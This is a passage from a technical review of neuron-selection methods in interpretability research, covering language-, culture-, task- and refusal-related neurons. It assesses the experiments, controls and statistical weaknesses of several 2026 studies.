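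With a second selection method, the same intervention raised Llama's exact matches on Chinese from 56% to 61%. This method counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds a 90th percentile. The printed formula uses the neuron's own 90th percentile in that language, which would give every neuron a score of 10%, so the threshold presumably comes from a wider set of activations. The method does not compare languages, so it can select neurons that are highly active in all of them, and its lists unsurprisingly barely overlapped with LAPE's.

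Setting the neurons to zero never lowered accuracy on XNLI by more than 1.6 points. On XQuAD, however, zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered exact matches in all six combinations of model and language, in the worst case from 47% to 14%. Mondal and colleagues' conclusion that zeroing hardly affects task performance therefore holds for XNLI but not for LAPE's neurons on XQuAD. These neurons seem to matter for answering questions in a language, even though pushing them towards typical values doesn't help. The two findings are compatible because the model already activates these neurons when it reads Hindi, and fixing them at a constant removes any information they carry about the particular question.

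Fine-tuning only the neurons of a language did not improve performance either, and fine-tuning random neurons worked about as well. This comparison was not very sensitive, because Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers every time, which may have been enough to learn the task.

Verma and colleagues tested what the neurons respond to by rewriting text from languages such as Hindi in the Latin alphabet, keeping the words and their order, and running LAPE on both versions. If the selected neurons represented Hindi regardless of script, the two lists should largely agree. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap was typically below 0.3, where 1 means identical lists. Romanised text also shared almost no neurons with English. Removing the accents from the romanised Hindi produced yet another list. The pattern persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanised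 text fairly well, so a failure to understand it doesn't explain the result.

Shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script, changed the lists much less. The overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Korean.

This is partly because LAPE compares firing rates between languages, and a change of script changes nearly every token. A neuron that responds to Devanagari letters separates Hindi from English at least as well as one that responds to Hindi grammar, and LAPE can't distinguish them unless the data include Hindi in another script.

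Verma and colleagues also found that the neurons least affected by shuffling mattered more to the model. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected for both normal and shuffled text raised perplexity to 2.79 times its original value, compared with 1.06 times for matched random neurons and 1.08 times for neurons selected for normal text alone. Because shuffling changes the lists so little, the neurons selected for both probably outnumbered those selected for normal text alone, which may explain part of the difference.

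In a related test, Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons selected only for Hindi in its own script with averages from English. Perplexity on Hindi rose to 7.74 times its original value in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3.2-1B, it fell to 0.31 times its original value, and the model began to write in English. This test is harder to interpret because a push towards English should have raised perplexity on a fixed set of Hindi sentences in both models.

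### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE misses neurons like neuron 1 in the invented example used to compare scores, whose activation is positive for every class. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a selector, DLN, that uses the full range of activations:

1. For each neuron, estimate the distribution of its activation in each of seven languages, from 100,000 tokens per language.
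2. For each pair of languages, compute the overlap, which is the area that lies under both curves. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never meet.
3. Split the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible.
4. Assign the neuron to the smaller group, which may contain one language or several.
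5. Keep the neuron if that largest overlap is below a threshold.

Two normal distributions with the same spread overlap by 32% when their means are two standard deviations apart and by 1.2% when they are five apart. Neuron 1's means differ by five standard deviations, so DLN would rate it as highly specific to class A. Neuron 3 would count as a neuron for both A and B.

The threshold is still a quota, however, since it is a low percentile of the overlaps in the model, usually the first.

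The paper tested each neuron by replacing its activation with its average over the other languages, using text that was not used to select the neurons. LAPE and DLN assigned some neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to single languages. The table divides these neurons into three groups and gives the average rise in loss on Wikipedia text.

| Selected by | Neurons | Rise on the target language | Rise on other languages |
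| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Both | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| DLN only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |

The neurons that only LAPE selected were the most numerous and had the weakest and least specific effect. The whole DLN list raised the loss by about 1.20, roughly twice the sum of the increases from its two parts, which suggests that the parts are partly redundant.

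This intervention could favour DLN, because it shifts a neuron most when the neuron's distributions are far apart, and DLN selects such neurons. To test this, the paper shifted random neurons from the same layers, each by the same number of standard deviations as a selected neuron. The loss rose by only 0.013, equally for the target language and the others, so the size of the shift can't explain the effect. This control is stricter than those used in most studies in this field.

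Replacing the selected neurons' activations lowered accuracy on a reading test by 4.9 points in the target language and barely changed it in other languages. Replacing the activations of the neurons on LAPE's longer lists lowered target-language accuracy by 2.8 points.

Chinese was an exception. Neurons assigned to Chinese alone had almost no effect, with a rise in loss of 0.01. But 232 neurons assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. A search that allowed only one language per neuron would have correctly shown that Chinese has hardly any neurons of its own, but it would have missed the ones Chinese shares with Japanese.

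Some English neurons had a positive average activation on English, and others had a negative one. Using the 68 positive neurons to steer the model from another language into English produced English output 96% of the time, but steering from English into another language worked only 15% of the time. The negative neurons succeeded 71% and 75% of the time, respectively. LAPE ignores negative activations, so the English neurons it found behaved like the positive group, steering the model into English 97% of the time and out of it 1% of the time.

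### Neurons for a culture

In their study of culture-sensitive neurons, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues compared several selectors in three vision-language models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They used questions from CVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about pictures of things such as local foods and landmarks.

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues studied 25 cultures, each defined as a pair of a country and a language, such as Ireland and Irish, or a pool of related pairs. They asked every question in English to avoid simply selecting neurons for a language. They used 5,178 questions to select neurons and a separate 5,196 to test them. Five selectors each picked 1% of the neurons in the part of the model that processes text and image tokens together: random choice (with one set for all cultures), firing probability, a version of LAPE, the mean activation difference and the margin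 score ConAct.

They then zeroed the selected neurons and asked the test questions again. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the culture the neurons were selected for ("same") and on the other cultures.

| Selector | Qwen, same | Qwen, others | Pangea, same | Pangea, others | LLaVA, same | LLaVA, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | −0.19 | – | +1.02 | – | −0.50 | – |
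| Firing probability | +0.96 | +1.07 | +1.00 | +0.89 | −2.50 | −2.74 |
| LAPE | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| Mean activation difference | −4.64 | −1.31 | −4.20 | −1.34 | −1.46 | −0.53 |
| ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.33 | −0.72 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

Intervening on the neurons selected by ConAct had a clearly culture-specific effect in Qwen and Pangea. Intervening on those selected by mean activation difference reduced performance on the target culture almost as much, but reduced performance on the other cultures about twice as much as ConAct did. Selecting neurons by firing probability, which does not compare cultures, produced no culture-specific effect in any model.

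The random set was not matched for layer or activation, so it is a weak control. The neurons selected for other cultures are a much better control, because they were selected by the same rule and in the same numbers. In Qwen, ablating the neurons ConAct selected for a culture changed 12.6% of the answers about that culture, while ablating another culture's neurons changed 4.3%. The neurons contribute to answering questions about a culture but are far from necessary, since most answers stayed the same without them.

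The result for LLaVA is less certain. Disabling LAPE's neurons lowered accuracy the most, but equally for all cultures. Disabling ConAct's neurons lowered accuracy on their own culture by only 0.76 points more than on the others. With about 5,200 test questions and a tenth of the answers changing, chance alone could easily move the average by 0.4 points, so this is weak evidence of specialisation. Selecting neurons by mean activation difference gave a slightly larger accuracy gap than ConAct, while ConAct was ahead in the share of answers changed.

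Effects on single cultures are even noisier. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues report that ablating the Egyptian neurons in Qwen noticeably affected its performance on questions about the Oromo-speaking part of Ethiopia, and they note that both cultures are African. But there are only 107 test questions about the Oromo-speaking culture, and 25 cultures give 600 such pairs in which a pattern could appear by chance.

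ConAct puts a fixed 1% of neurons on each culture's list and never assigns a neuron to two cultures, so with 25 cultures it labels a quarter of all the neurons examined "culture-sensitive". The ablations on new questions show that the lists contain neurons with a specific effect, but not that 1% is the right number or that most neurons on a list contribute.

It is also unclear which layers contain the neurons. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues say in their introduction that the neurons are concentrated in middle to late layers, but in their detailed counts for Qwen, most of the selected neurons are in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8. The distribution depends on the selector.

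### Neurons for a task

A task can be a class too. In the comparison by *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*, 28 neurons mattered when the selection contrasted a task with random text, and 28 with a high average influence on all text did not. The study's main aim was practical. It used neurons to choose training data for a new language model:

1. Run a text through an existing model and compute each neuron's influence, defined as the size of its contribution to its layer's output.
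2. List the top 0.3% of neurons in every layer.
3. Do the same for examples of the target task, and count how often each neuron appears on their lists.
4. Rank candidate training texts by how well their lists match those of the task.

Models trained on the best-matching fifth of the data averaged 49.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for models trained on a random fifth and 48.8% for an earlier method that compares texts by their embeddings.

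Step 2 uses raw influence, so neurons that are influential on all text will be on every list. They don't harm the ranking, because each adds the same amount to every candidate's score, but including them would be a serious flaw in an explanation of which neurons perform the task. According to the abstract, switching off the selected neurons, 0.12% of the model, reduced performance by 23.5%, but some of that loss may come from neurons the model needs for everything. The comparison between the two sets of 28 is better evidence of specificity.

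### An audit of neuron selectors

*Faithfulness to Refusal* tests seven selectors in the same way. It treats each output of any weight matrix in a transformer block, including the attention layers, as a neuron. Each selector ranks these neurons, and the test then zeroes either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked ones. If the selector is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons should do little damage, and zeroing the highest-ranked ones should do a lot.

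The selectors are random choice, the size of a neuron's weights, mean absolute activation, Wanda (which multiplies weights by the typical size of their inputs), relevance propagation, integrated gradients, and a ranking that combines the last two. The table shows five of these selectors on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 30% of neurons removed. The second column gives the overlap between the lists made from 8 texts and from 128 texts.

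| Selector | Overlap of lists | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanda | 0.98 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.93 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Combined ranking | 0.73 | 66 | 1.5 million |
| Relevance propagation | 0.64 | 830 | 8.3 million |

The selectors with the most reproducible lists were the worst at finding dispensable neurons. A neuron's typical activation is easy to measure from a few texts, but it is a poor guide to how much later layers depend on that neuron. Reproducibility is therefore a useful check on sampling noise, but it isn't evidence that the score measures the right thing. Even the best selector damaged the model considerably, leaving it with a perplexity of 66, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 66 equally likely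 tokens.

The audit then tests whether the selectors can find neurons for one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. For each request, it takes the difference between the model's scores for typical openings of a refusal ("Unfortunately") and of a compliant answer ("Sure"). It attributes this difference to neurons and selects those that favour compliance more on harmful requests than on similar harmless ones. A penalty excludes neurons that matter for language in general. Zeroing the selected neurons should make the model refuse.

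In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, attribution-based neuron lists raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of matched harmless requests. The intact model refused 49% of requests involving hate, and zeroing neurons chosen by mean activation lowered this to 12%.

For the relevance-propagation lists, the audit also zeroed random neurons in the same numbers per layer:

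| Type of request | Share of neurons zeroed | Refusals, selected neurons | Refusals, random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The choice of neurons within each layer clearly matters, but the edits were less specific than they appeared from the first figures. On a harder set of harmless requests that look suspicious, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Removing 10% of the neurons for medical and legal requests also destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic.

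Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both produced working lists of neurons, but the lists were mostly different. The overlap between their top 1%, measured as the share of distinct neurons in the combined lists that appeared in both, was 3% to 6% in every model and for every type of request. Two lists of 100 would therefore have about 6 to 11 neurons in common, not the 3 to 6 given in the audit. This is about ten times what chance would give, but still far from agreement.

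*Faithfulness to Refusal* attributes the different lists to redundancy, but this need not mean that one list duplicates the other. The model may comply because many neurons together outweigh the signals for refusal. Removing any large enough group of them would then make the model refuse, so two quite different lists can both work. If the lists were true duplicates, removing only one would change nothing.

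### Neurons or sparse-autoencoder features

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are the right unit, because superposition would spread features over several of them. They often use sparse-autoencoder features instead, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder combines, a few at a time, to reconstruct a layer's activation vector. Researchers can score, select and ablate these features just as they do neurons. However, they have to train an extra network, and its imperfect reconstruction leaves an error that no feature accounts for.

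Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether features really give shorter lists than neurons. They used a standard test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences per sentence type, took the top k as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right verb form. They computed two measures:

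- Faithfulness: (m with only the circuit working − m with everything ablated) / (m intact − m with everything ablated).
- Completeness: the same formula, with m for everything except the circuit working as the first term.

If m is 5 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated, 4.8 with only the circuit kept, and 0.2 with only the circuit ablated, then faithfulness is 0.96 and completeness is 0.04. The ideal values are 1 and 0, at which the circuit is both sufficient and necessary in the terms used earlier.

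Earlier comparisons favoured features over neurons partly because of where they measured the neurons. A transformer layer contains a block that computes many neuron activations, each with its own nonlinearity, and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the block's output. These studies treated each coordinate of that output as a neuron. When Arora and colleagues used the activations from before the matrix multiplication, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This is some of the most direct evidence that neuron axes are special, since both sets of coordinates come from the same block.

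With integrated gradients, circuits still needed somewhat more neurons than features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which is based on relevance propagation. RelP treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a value fixed for the given input, then multiplies the activation by the resulting gradient. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly ideal faithfulness and completeness. This count includes a neuron once for each token position where the circuit uses it, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

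The sentence templates and the singular and plural classes were simple, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

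The researchers chose the factor for each group from a range of −4 to 4, which made the test easier to pass. In a stronger result, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the dataset's 50 questions.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, starts from an example published by Goodfire, in which a language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Without a certain group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the hero. Yavuz asks how many of the neurons in such a group are needed, and whether other neurons would have the same effect. He used groups of 12 neurons and tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each.

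The first experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual tests for the wrong reason. Yavuz took 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that had strong effects on questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the margin, the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effect was just as clear on rephrased and new questions. But when he replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed.

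The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, with a typical value of 2.5 and a typical deviation of 0.12. They apparently supply a constant that the model relies on, much like the massive activations described earlier, and show no sign of carrying information about Paris or Stockholm. Checking activations on other inputs of the same kind can reveal this problem, which random controls can't detect.

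The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and kept the 10 or 11 questions that each could answer. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This moved the model's preference from the final answer (Scar, in this example) to the intermediate one (Simba) in 28 of 32 cases, while the same change to 12 random neurons never did.

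| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions flipped by the full group | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips a question | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect on the group's own question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median effect on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

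The effects in the last two rows are in units of the original margin, so a value above 1 flips the answer. The groups transferred poorly to other questions but well to other wordings of the same question, where the subsets ranked in almost the same order by effect (a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98). Part of the effect came from disruption alone. Activations from an unrelated two-step question, which contained no information about Simba, reduced the margin by 85% to 92% at the median, nearly enough to flip the answer.

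When the model was unsure, with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 questions had two flipping subsets with no neuron in common, compared with 4 of 13 questions with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data and describes this result as exploratory, but the same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. A group could then split into two flipping subsets only if its total effect was at least twice the margin, which is easier when the margin is small. The effects did add up fairly well, although large subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects.

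The models are small and were tested on few questions. Yavuz also confirmed the separate subsets only by the margin, without checking the text the model would generate. The 12 candidates were mostly neurons with strong individual effects, so the experiment would have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

### What makes a set unique

Arora and colleagues' short circuits and Yavuz's interchangeable subsets need not conflict, because they answer different questions. Yavuz looked for sets that change an answer when altered. It isn't unusual for two separate sets to have this effect, just as cutting either of two links breaks a chain. Arora and colleagues looked for a set that produces the right answer on its own. Two separate sets can both do this only if each can substitute for the other, in which case ablating one wouldn't destroy the behaviour.

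A completeness near 0 therefore limits which other circuits could perform the task. If the model can't make the verb agree without the 200 neurons, no set made up entirely of other neurons can be sufficient, unless ablating still more neurons restores the behaviour. Any alternative circuit has to include some of the 200, but the rest of its neurons could all be different. Yavuz cites work by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different circuits for the same task in language models, all of them sparse and faithful.

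The ablations in these studies show that a set of neurons works, but none of them can show by itself that the model has no other such set. Of the 6,570 neurons on either the DLN or the LAPE list, only 989 were on both, yet ablating either list affected the right languages. The neurons selected by the two attribution methods in the refusal audit overlapped even less.

Only the neurons that appear in every working set could be called "the" neurons for an answer. In the *Lion King* question, Yavuz checked four subsets of four neurons that made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba", and all four contained the same two neurons. Finding such shared neurons requires comparing all the working sets at once, because every two sets can share a neuron without any neuron being common to all of them, as with {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. A complete search takes 4,096 runs per question with 12 candidate neurons and would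 take about a billion with 30. For longer lists, researchers can therefore only sample the subsets, and a neuron that seems indispensable may have a substitute in a subset they never tried.
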